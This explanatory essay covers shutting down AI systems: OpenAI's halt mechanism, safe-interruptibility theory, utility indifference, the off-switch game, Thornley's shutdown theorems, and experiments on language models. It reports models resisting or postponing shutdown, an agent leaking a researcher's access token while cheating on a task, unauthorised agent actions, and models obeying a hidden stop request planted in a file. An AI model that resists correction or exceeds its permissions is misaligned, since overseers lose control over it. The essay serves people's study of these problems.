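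In November OpenAI introduced a central halt system. Its *Control Room* promises to halt a research job's model output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. Raj (2026) explains how it works in *Stopped in 35 secs*. Each job must send its identity number with every request for model output, and the software that runs the model checks whether that job still has permission. When a monitor or a researcher stops the job, the system records it as terminated and refuses further requests. The halt can take up to 35 seconds because the software briefly stores recent permissions to cope with the volume of requests. OpenAI is trying to reduce this delay to zero.

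The check happens where the model runs, so it doesn't depend on each researcher having written a working stop into their own program. If a system like this had worked on 20 September, the run could have ended less than 19 minutes after the trouble began instead of nearly three hours after. But Control Room halts the model abruptly, and CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that the rest of the job may keep running without it. The job might save its work and close down properly, or it might be in the middle of rewriting a file, depending on how its programmer prepared for a refusal.

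If Control Room breaks down, it rejects every request, so one fault can interrupt all the research jobs that use models at once. OpenAI accepts the risk of mass needless stops because it considers unsupervised models worse, and it can tolerate them because most of what those jobs do stays inside sealed environments. CIOL adds that the company has not published how often it has used the system or how many false alerts have led to a stop. Both figures are needed to work out how many long runs finish.

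### Effects that nobody can take back

The engineers' methods all depend on someone being able to restore, withhold or make up for what a system has done, so they fail when its actions have irreversible effects outside it. The question that OpenAI's model sent to the chatbot is a mild example, since no checkpoint could unsend it. TechSpot describes a worse one, in which an internal model trying to cheat on a theorem-proving task published a researcher's access token for GitHub, a site for sharing code. The token works like a password, and cancelling it prevents further use but doesn't undo any copying a stranger may already have done. After reviewing its models' activity, OpenAI informed more than 100 organisations of unauthorised actions by its agents, according to The Straits Times. For many such actions, telling the people affected may be the only compensation available.

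At the speed of Knight's router, a system can make more than 50,000 trades in 35 seconds, and the other party to each trade may since have sold the shares to somebody else. Exchanges can cancel trades, as they did after the flash crash, but only because their rules allow it and other traders accept the result. Whether an action can be reversed often depends as much on institutions like these as on the machine.

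Restoring a system to a checkpoint can make things worse if conditions have changed since the checkpoint was saved. The old code that Knight's technicians put back on seven servers had run safely for years only because no incoming orders had carried the setting that started Power Peg.

OpenAI's halt is most useful when its models have the least access to other systems. When employees start using a model for practical work, it leaves the sealed environment and can reach the internet and the company's internal messages, source code and infrastructure, according to 日本時事新聞. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that alignment and system-level controls become more important as models gain this access. An abrupt stop at that stage could leave a change to the company's software half finished, or come after colleagues have already acted on a message from the model.

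A designer can avoid some of this by having a system prepare all its work in private and leave the irreversible steps until last. A person can then inspect the result before it takes effect, as Johnson and Kobler wanted, and can stop the system at any time before then without harming anyone. This works well for writing software or planning a route, but not for tasks that require interacting with the world throughout. An agent negotiating a contract has to make offers before it knows how the talks will end, and if someone stops it halfway, the other side still knows what it was willing to pay.

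## Can a learning system be built to accept being stopped?

OpenAI's Control Room cuts a model off from outside, so it works whether or not the model cooperates. Other methods depend partly on the system being stopped. Yue's agent had to read her messages and act on them, and a robot that can reach its own off switch has to leave it alone. A system that learns or plans may have an incentive to avoid being stopped, even without a will of its own, because a stopped system usually scores fewer points.

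### What interruptions teach

Suppose a warehouse robot can deliver a box by a short route for 10 points or by a long one for 7. The short route crosses a corridor where people work, and half the time someone there stops the robot, which then earns nothing. A robot that averages its actual results values the short route at 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5, so it learns to take the long one. The people only wanted the robot to stop when it was in their way, but stopping it taught it to avoid them.

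Orseau and Armstrong, in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), call a learner safely interruptible if, roughly, it ends up acting as well as it would if nobody were ever going to interrupt it again. They showed that this can depend on a single term in the learning rule. Two standard methods, Q-learning and Sarsa, both keep a table of estimates $Q(s,a)$, the total future reward to expect from taking action $a$ in situation $s$. After each action the learner receives a reward $r$, finds itself in a new situation $s'$ and revises its estimate:

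$$\text{Q-learning:}\quad Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\,[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\,]$$

$$\text{Sarsa:}\quad Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\,[\,r + \gamma\, Q(s',a'_{\text{taken}})\,]$$

Here $\alpha$ sets how far one result moves the estimate, and $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for less. Q-learning updates the estimate using the best action available in the new situation, while Sarsa uses the action the learner takes there.

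In the corridor the robot can go on, which is worth 10, or halt, which is worth 0 (ignoring $\gamma$ for simplicity). An interruption forces it to halt. Q-learning always updates with the larger value, so its estimate for the short route settles at 10. Sarsa updates with the value of the action the robot takes, which is 10 on half the trips and 0 on the rest, so its estimate settles around 5 and the robot switches to the long route. Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible and Sarsa is not. They also fixed Sarsa with a small change that makes it update, after an interruption, with an action drawn from its own strategy instead of the one people forced on it.

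Some of the proof's conditions are demanding. The interruption has to override the robot's choice of action. If a locked gate blocks the corridor half the time instead, the gate is part of the world, and Q-learning arrives at 5 as well. The robot must also be able to get from any situation to any other, so the proof does not cover irreversible accidents, which are a main reason for wanting a stop button.

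The oddest condition is that the robot must sometimes ignore the button. Q-learning has to keep trying every action in every situation, and it can't do that if people always stop it in the same place. Under one schedule that satisfies the proof, the robot obeys with probability $1 - 1/\ln t$ at step $t$, which is about 86 per cent at step 1,000 and 93 per cent at step one million. The schedule allows for an operator who presses the button at every opportunity, so a robot that people rarely stop could become reliably obedient much sooner.

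Orseau and Armstrong extended a weaker form of the result to an ideal learner that eventually acts optimally in any deterministic world a computer could simulate. Nobody can build such a learner, since it would need unlimited computation, but it is a counterexample to the idea that great intelligence alone must make a system resist interruption. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether the result extends to methods that adjust a strategy directly without first estimating the value of each action, the kind developers mostly use to train language models.

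Safe interruptibility also has a drawback. A robot that acts as if nobody will ever stop it again has no reason to prepare for a stop. If its owners switch it off at 2 a.m. every night, it may start a long job at 1:55. Orseau and Armstrong recognised that scheduled interruptions might need a completely different solution, because people want the robot to expect these stops and leave its work in good order.

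### Tailgating, and a button on the floor

A group of learners can get around interruptions even if each of them would be safe on its own. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of two self-driving cars on a narrow road. Each car earns reward for speed and loses a little for getting too close to the car in front. Adam, in the front car, often takes over to brake, except when Bob's car is right behind him, for fear of a collision. Bob's car learns that tailgating is worth the small penalty, since Adam then never slows it down. Adam's controls still work, but he no longer dares to use them when there is snow on the road.

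El Mhamdi and colleagues proved that their version of safe interruptibility is possible if every learner can observe what all the others do and the learning rule does not depend on interruptions. Learners that see only their own actions also need a signal that marks interruptions, so they can discard the affected experience. Orseau and Armstrong warn that simply deleting interrupted episodes is likely to introduce its own bias, so these learners have to choose carefully what to discard.

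*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) turned the problem into a test. A program crosses a small grid, losing 1 point per step and gaining 50 at the goal. The direct path crosses a tile that has a 50 per cent chance of holding the program there until the episode ends, after at most 100 steps. A detour takes it over a button that disables this interruption. If the direct path takes 8 steps and the detour 14 (invented figures), the direct path earns either 42 or −100, an average of −29, while the detour always earns 36. Disabling the interruption therefore earns the program 65 more points on average.

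Leike and colleagues judged the programs by a hidden score that counts only uninterrupted episodes. The direct path scores higher, 42 to 36. They tried two leading learning programs of the time on a set of such tests. Both learned to collect the visible reward quite well but did badly on the hidden scores. Leike and colleagues expected this, because neither program had any way to pursue a goal it could not observe. The guarantee for Q-learning would not have helped either, since the tile traps the program in place instead of overriding its choice of action.

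### A planner that knows about the button

These learners find out what the stop button does by being stopped, but a system that plans with a model of the world can work it out before anyone has pressed the button. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) recounts four requirements set for such a system in 2015 by Nate Soares and colleagues, who introduced the word "corrigibility" to this field. The system should tolerate or help its programmers' attempts to change it or turn it off, and should not deceive or manipulate them. It should also tend to repair safety measures that break, and preserve the programmers' ability to correct it as it develops.

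One proposal, due to Armstrong, is *utility indifference*. Suppose an agent expects to achieve 100 if it keeps working and 0 if someone presses the button. It would give up anything less than 100 to prevent the press. The designers therefore write a compensation into its goal:

$$U = \begin{cases} U_{\text{work}} & \text{if nobody presses the button} \\ U_{\text{stop}} + C & \text{if somebody does} \end{cases}$$

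With $C = 100$, both cases are worth 100, so the agent gains nothing by preventing or causing a press. The compensation exists only as a number in the agent's goal, so nobody has to pay it.

Soares and colleagues developed this idea and found serious flaws in it. An agent that is indifferent to the button has no reason to keep it working. If the wire to the button breaks and repairing it would lower the agent's score from 100 to 99, the agent will leave it broken. For the same reason, it will make no effort to put a working button on another machine it builds. It also plans as if nobody will press the button, so it has the same problem as the robot that starts a long job at 1:55.

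The compensation can give the agent a strong reason to cause button presses. Suppose the work will turn out to be worth 100 or 0 with equal probability, and the designers set $C$ to the average value of the work in cases where nobody presses the button. That average is 50 if presses are unrelated to how the work goes. But if the agent can arrange for someone to press the button exactly when the work is failing, the remaining cases are all worth 100. The compensation then rises to 100, and the agent scores 100 whether or not the button is pressed. Designers can remove this incentive by calculating $C$ as if presses were unrelated to the work, but the agent still has no reason to repair the button. *The Veto Variable* (2026) lists building a stably indifferent agent as an unsolved design problem.

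### The off-switch game

Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Stuart Russell took a different approach in 2017. In their *off-switch game*, the machine is uncertain what people want and gets no compensation for being stopped. A stop gives it information, because if a person who knows better switches it off, carrying on would probably have been a mistake by the machine's own standards.

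Suppose the machine can take an action worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 otherwise. If it acts at once, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If it first lets a person who never makes mistakes veto the action, the person allows the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad, so the expected value is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. Disabling the off switch would therefore work against the machine's own goal.

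Real overseers make mistakes. If the person decides wrongly with probability $e$, whether the action is good or bad, deferring is worth

$$0.6(1-e)(10) + 0.4\,e\,(-10) = 6 - 10e$$

This falls below 2 once $e$ is above 0.4. More generally, if the action is good with probability $p$, where $p$ is at least one half, the gain from deferring is $10(1 - p - e)$. Deferring is therefore better than acting alone only when the person's error rate is lower than the machine's chance of being wrong.

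So the incentive shrinks as the machine becomes more certain. At $p = 0.99$, a person who errs 2 per cent of the time is no longer worth asking. That is reasonable if $p$ is accurate, but $p$ is the machine's own estimate. Its uncertainty protects people only if it covers the things they forgot to put into the goal. In Wiener's war game, a machine that treated its score as a complete measure of what people wanted would be certain that the plan was good, and it would treat a general's veto to save his cities as a mistake.

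If the person wrongly vetoes a share $f$ of good actions and misses a share $m$ of bad ones, deferring in the example is worth $6(1-f) - 4m$. Johnson and Kobler worried about people who approve whatever a computer prints. For such a person $f = 0$ and $m = 1$, so deferring is worth 2, the same as acting without asking, and the machine would stop asking if each request took a little time. If the person catches every bad action but vetoes more than two thirds of the good ones, deferring is worth less than 2, and the machine does better by not asking. Needless stops therefore waste work and also give a machine of this kind less reason to accept stops from someone who often makes them wrongly.

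### Thornley's theorems

The philosopher Elliott Thornley wanted a safeguard that would work even if a system's goals turned out to be wrong. In *The Shutdown Problem* (2024), he poses the problem of designing an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, does not try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. He proves three theorems about why such an agent is hard to design.

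According to Thornley's first theorem, an agent that prefers one outcome to the other will try to influence the shutdown button. Suppose it values continuing to run at 100 and being shut down at 20. If it leaves the button alone, it estimates a 50 per cent chance of a press, so the expected value is 60. If it interferes, the chance falls to 10 per cent and the expected value rises to 92. Thornley derives the theorem from six conditions. Most are ordinary consistency requirements; for example, an agent that prefers A to B and B to C must also prefer A to C.

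An agent might avoid the first theorem's conclusion by having no preference about the button, but the second theorem shows that this is rarely possible. For example, an agent whose goal is to discover facts can have a short run or a long one and find between 0 and 5 facts in either, which gives 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one. If it is indifferent between a short run with 3 facts and a long run with 3, it must prefer a long run with 4 facts to that short run, because it prefers 4 facts to 3 in a long run. By the same reasoning, it can be indifferent in at most 6 of the 36 pairs. In the other 30, it has a reason to influence when it stops.

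The third theorem is that the more patient an agent is, the more it will give up to prevent its shutdown. An agent can't be very useful without patience. It should be willing, for example, to give up 50 facts today to find 101 tomorrow. But if someone may shut it down tonight, it will also be willing to give up 50 facts today to prevent that.

One of the six conditions in the first theorem is that the agent does not object to interfering with the button as such. Thornley doubts that training an agent to object would be reliable, because there are so many ways to interfere that the agent might learn to avoid only those it met in training. The CoinRun program, which learned to run to the right instead of seeking the coin, gives his doubt some support.

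*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) looks more directly at what a trained agent will do in unfamiliar situations. Any goal under which shutting down is best can be turned into one under which a patient enough agent avoids shutdown, by swapping the value the goal gives to being shut down with the value it gives to some state the agent can keep returning to. With ten such states, each goal that favours shutdown has ten counterparts that do not. If all goals that fit the training are equally likely, the agent will very probably avoid shutdown.

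### Would an agent ignore a clear request?

Thorstad thinks these results prove much less than people have concluded from them. He objects specifically to their use as evidence that people could not shut down a system that was about to cause an existential catastrophe. His example is his dog, who would rather eat something disgusting than not, but drops it when told to. An agent may likewise prefer to keep running until someone asks it to stop, and then prefer to stop. A serious request is evidence that carrying on would be harmful, as in the off-switch game. An agent that cares at all about what people want will also treat ignoring a request as different from continuing when nobody has made one.

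The obvious reply is that Thornley wants a safeguard for agents that may not care what people want. Thorstad answers that an agent that does not always do what people want is very different from one so indifferent to them that it would cause a catastrophe after an emphatic warning. He gives the example of his dog, which often disobeys him but will not eat him. He is right that the theorems do not show that agents will be this indifferent, and anyone who uses them to predict a catastrophe needs a further argument. But even a modest chance that an agent will ignore requests may be enough to justify installing a safeguard.

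Thorstad's objection to Krakovna and Kramar is stronger. Their assumption treats training as if it taught an agent nothing about new situations. Someone who has learned not to steal will not steal an unattended albino snake just because they have never seen one before, and modern systems also apply much of what they learn to new situations. They sometimes carry over the wrong thing, as the CoinRun program did, but a small change to its training levels helped a great deal. That would be hard to explain if every goal that fitted the training were equally likely.

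### Agents with no preference about when they stop

Thornley proposes dropping one condition of the second theorem, that for any two outcomes the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent. People often don't meet this condition. Someone who cannot choose between a career in law and one in music will probably still be unable to choose if the law firm offers £100 more, so they were not exactly indifferent. Thornley wants agents to lack preferences in the same way between any two runs of different lengths, while still preferring 4 facts to 3 within runs of the same length. He calls this condition POST, for "preferences only between same-length trajectories".

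Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, explain why such an agent should leave the button alone. With some further conditions, POST implies that the agent compares plans by adding up how well each would do at every possible length, and ignores how likely each length is. Here is an invented choice:

| Plan | Result if it stops early | Result if it stops late | Chance of stopping late |
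|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 4 | 10 | 50% |
| Interfere with it | 3 | 9 | 90% |

An ordinary agent compares the average results, 7 if it leaves the button alone and 8.4 if it interferes, so it interferes. Thornley's kind of agent adds up the results for each possible stopping time, which gives 4 + 10 if it leaves the button alone and 3 + 9 if it interferes. It leaves the button alone because interfering makes the result worse no matter when it stops.

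To train agents this way, researchers make them repeat the same task many times without any memory of earlier attempts, and reduce the reward for a length the agent has chosen too often. On attempt $i$, collecting a coin of value $c$ earns

$$\lambda^{\,a - (i-1)/k}\,\frac{c}{m}$$

where $a$ is how often the agent has already chosen this length, $k$ is the number of possible lengths, $m$ is the most it could collect in a run of this length, and $\lambda$ is a number below 1, say 0.9. Suppose there are two lengths and the agent has chosen the long one on all four earlier attempts. On the fifth, it gets 0.81 of the normal reward for a long run and 1.23 times the normal reward for a short one. Since it cannot remember its earlier choices, it can only balance them by choosing at random.

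In *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice*, Thornley and colleagues first tried this on simple programs that each learned a single small grid. Cullen and colleagues trained neural networks on many grids, each with a button that delayed shutdown, and tested them on new ones. In any given grid, networks with ordinary training always made the same choice about whether to delay shutdown. The new training made that choice fairly random, with a randomness score of about 0.75 out of 1. To the researchers' surprise, it also raised the share of available coins the networks collected, from 64–67 per cent to 74 per cent. They suspect that acting partly at random kept the networks from fitting the training grids too closely.

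A later version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* reports tests on two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. Researchers trained them on multiple-choice questions in which each option led to a run of fixed length. They then tested the models on a new type of question, in which a model could give something up to change its chance of an early shutdown. The average probability of choosing this trade fell from 62 to 30 per cent for Qwen and from 42 to 23 per cent for Llama. Added randomness alone would have moved the figures towards 50 per cent, so it does not explain these falls. But Llama generalised too far and became reluctant to affect its shutdown even when doing so would have improved the result at every length. Because the tests used small models answering questions about imaginary runs, they provide only early evidence about capable agents.

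### What it costs in usefulness

Thorstad's main objection to Thornley's agents is that people often want a longer run. Suppose a program can collect 1 coin in a short run, or 100 if it first presses a button that gives it more time. An ordinary program collects 100. One that chooses the length at random collects 50.5 on average, yet it gets the top score on Cullen and colleagues' measure, which is based on how much it collected relative to the length it chose.

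Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from usefulness in the everyday sense. They reply that an agent deployed in the world can rarely just choose how long it runs, because it faces some chance of shutdown at every moment. They expect it to behave much like a person who is certain that their actions cannot affect when they die, and who could still take on long projects. The researchers plan to test this but have not yet done so. If they are right, the agent would do worse mainly at jobs where staying in operation is part of the work. For example, a robot might not stop to recharge its battery when it should, if running out of power counts as a shutdown.

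In a comment on the later version, one of its authors concedes that POST does not stop an agent from creating other agents to work for it. Exact copies would share its lack of preference about shutdown, and the agent would have to retrain a copy to change that. It also would not give up anything to hide what it was doing, so people would probably notice. This is an improvement on the indifferent agent, though it depends on people watching.

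Cullen and colleagues list several rival proposals. Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson (2025) would give an agent the goal of being shut down and let it earn shutdown by doing useful work, but misbehaving may get it shut down sooner. R. J. Hudson (2025) would train agents to act as if they could reject any shutdown request without penalty, but to accept each request when it comes. An agent that expects to be free to refuse has no reason to prevent people from asking. Of the many proposals they list, Cullen and colleagues count only three that have been tested in experiments: Hudson's, their own, and Orseau and Armstrong's.

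### Do language models stop when asked?

Some language models have acted against shutdown in tests, and researchers disagree about why. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, whose study Thorstad considers the most comprehensive, concluded that the behaviour can be hard to remove. An explicit instruction to allow shutdown reduced it to 2 per cent or less in two OpenAI models, but only to 72 per cent in xAI's Grok 4. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind attribute the behaviour to ambiguous instructions, since the models had also been told to complete a task. The behaviour disappeared in their tests of three leading models once they explained exactly how to comply.

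The ambiguity explains much of the result, but this explanation is not entirely reassuring. Supervisors in a hurry give ambiguous instructions, and a model that interprets them in favour of its task will be hard to stop whatever the reason. The reason matters more when choosing a remedy, because clearer requests would fix a misunderstanding but might do little about a preference for finishing the task.

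Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*, removed one source of doubt, which is whether a request to stop really comes from someone entitled to make it. They inserted requests into recordings of programming work and let each model check the sender's digital signature before answering. Over 63,000 trials with seven models, the rate of failing to comply was 0.8 per cent on one set of tasks, 3.6 per cent on another and 1.4 per cent on real developers' sessions. They also ran trials without the signature check, and others in which they hid an unauthorised request in a file the model had to read. In those last trials, stopping was the mistake. The results for the set with the most failures were:

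| Model | Failed to stop, with signature check | Failed to stop, without it | Stopped for a hidden request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

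Models that cannot check who is asking tend to be either hard to stop or easy for a stranger to stop. Fable 5 ignored nearly a quarter of genuine stop requests when it could not check who sent them and none when it could, so much of its apparent resistance was probably caution about forgery. In 2016, Orseau and Armstrong had already suggested a digitally signed message as one way to trigger an interruption.

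Doubt about the sender does not explain everything, since 61 per cent of the failures in the developers' sessions came after the check had confirmed that the request was genuine. In about a quarter of the failures in those sessions, the model put the task first, and in 8 per cent it said it was nearly finished. After a warning that the budget was almost spent and an order to stop, Kimi wrote that it needed to apply its fix quickly "before running out of budget". In 18.5 per cent of the failures in the developers' sessions, the model agreed to stop but chose the action for postponing. The models' stated reasons may not be what caused their behaviour.

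A model's request for two minutes to finish may be justified, because leaving a change half-finished can be worse than completing it or never starting it. But the supervisor may have decided to stop it based on information the model lacks. A rule requiring the model to always stop and report what it is leaving unfinished would inform the supervisor and leave the decision with them.

### Systems that could refuse

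Wiener thought that complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) argues for a similar worry in more detail. A system far more capable than people might accept correction because it values doing so, but getting it to value the right things is the original problem. Engineers might build it so that it cannot get round its constraints, but nobody has shown how to do that for such a system. Or it might not be capable enough to get round them, but then it is not the kind of system in question. The paper allows a fourth possibility, that the system works out for itself that keeping people's trust is worthwhile.

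The list leaves out the kind of agent Thornley proposes, which could get round its constraints but has no reason to give anything up to do so. It only has to lack one kind of preference, not share people's values in general. Thornley expects this to be easier to train, because trainers can easily observe the length of a run and reward it accurately, but they can't directly observe whether a system has good values.

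Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, has suggested another approach, which is to reward deference and penalise attempts to avoid shutdown during training until accepting correction becomes a stable habit. *The Veto Variable* argues that human override hinders a system in pursuing almost any goal, but accepts that Christiano's approach is the strongest reply to this argument. The argument then holds only where the habit fails to carry over to conditions unlike those in training.

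Researchers can use simulations and weaker systems to test whether a learning system will accept being stopped. For a highly capable system, the most important test is a real situation in which resistance would succeed, but researchers cannot safely run that test unless they already have good reason to expect the system to stop.
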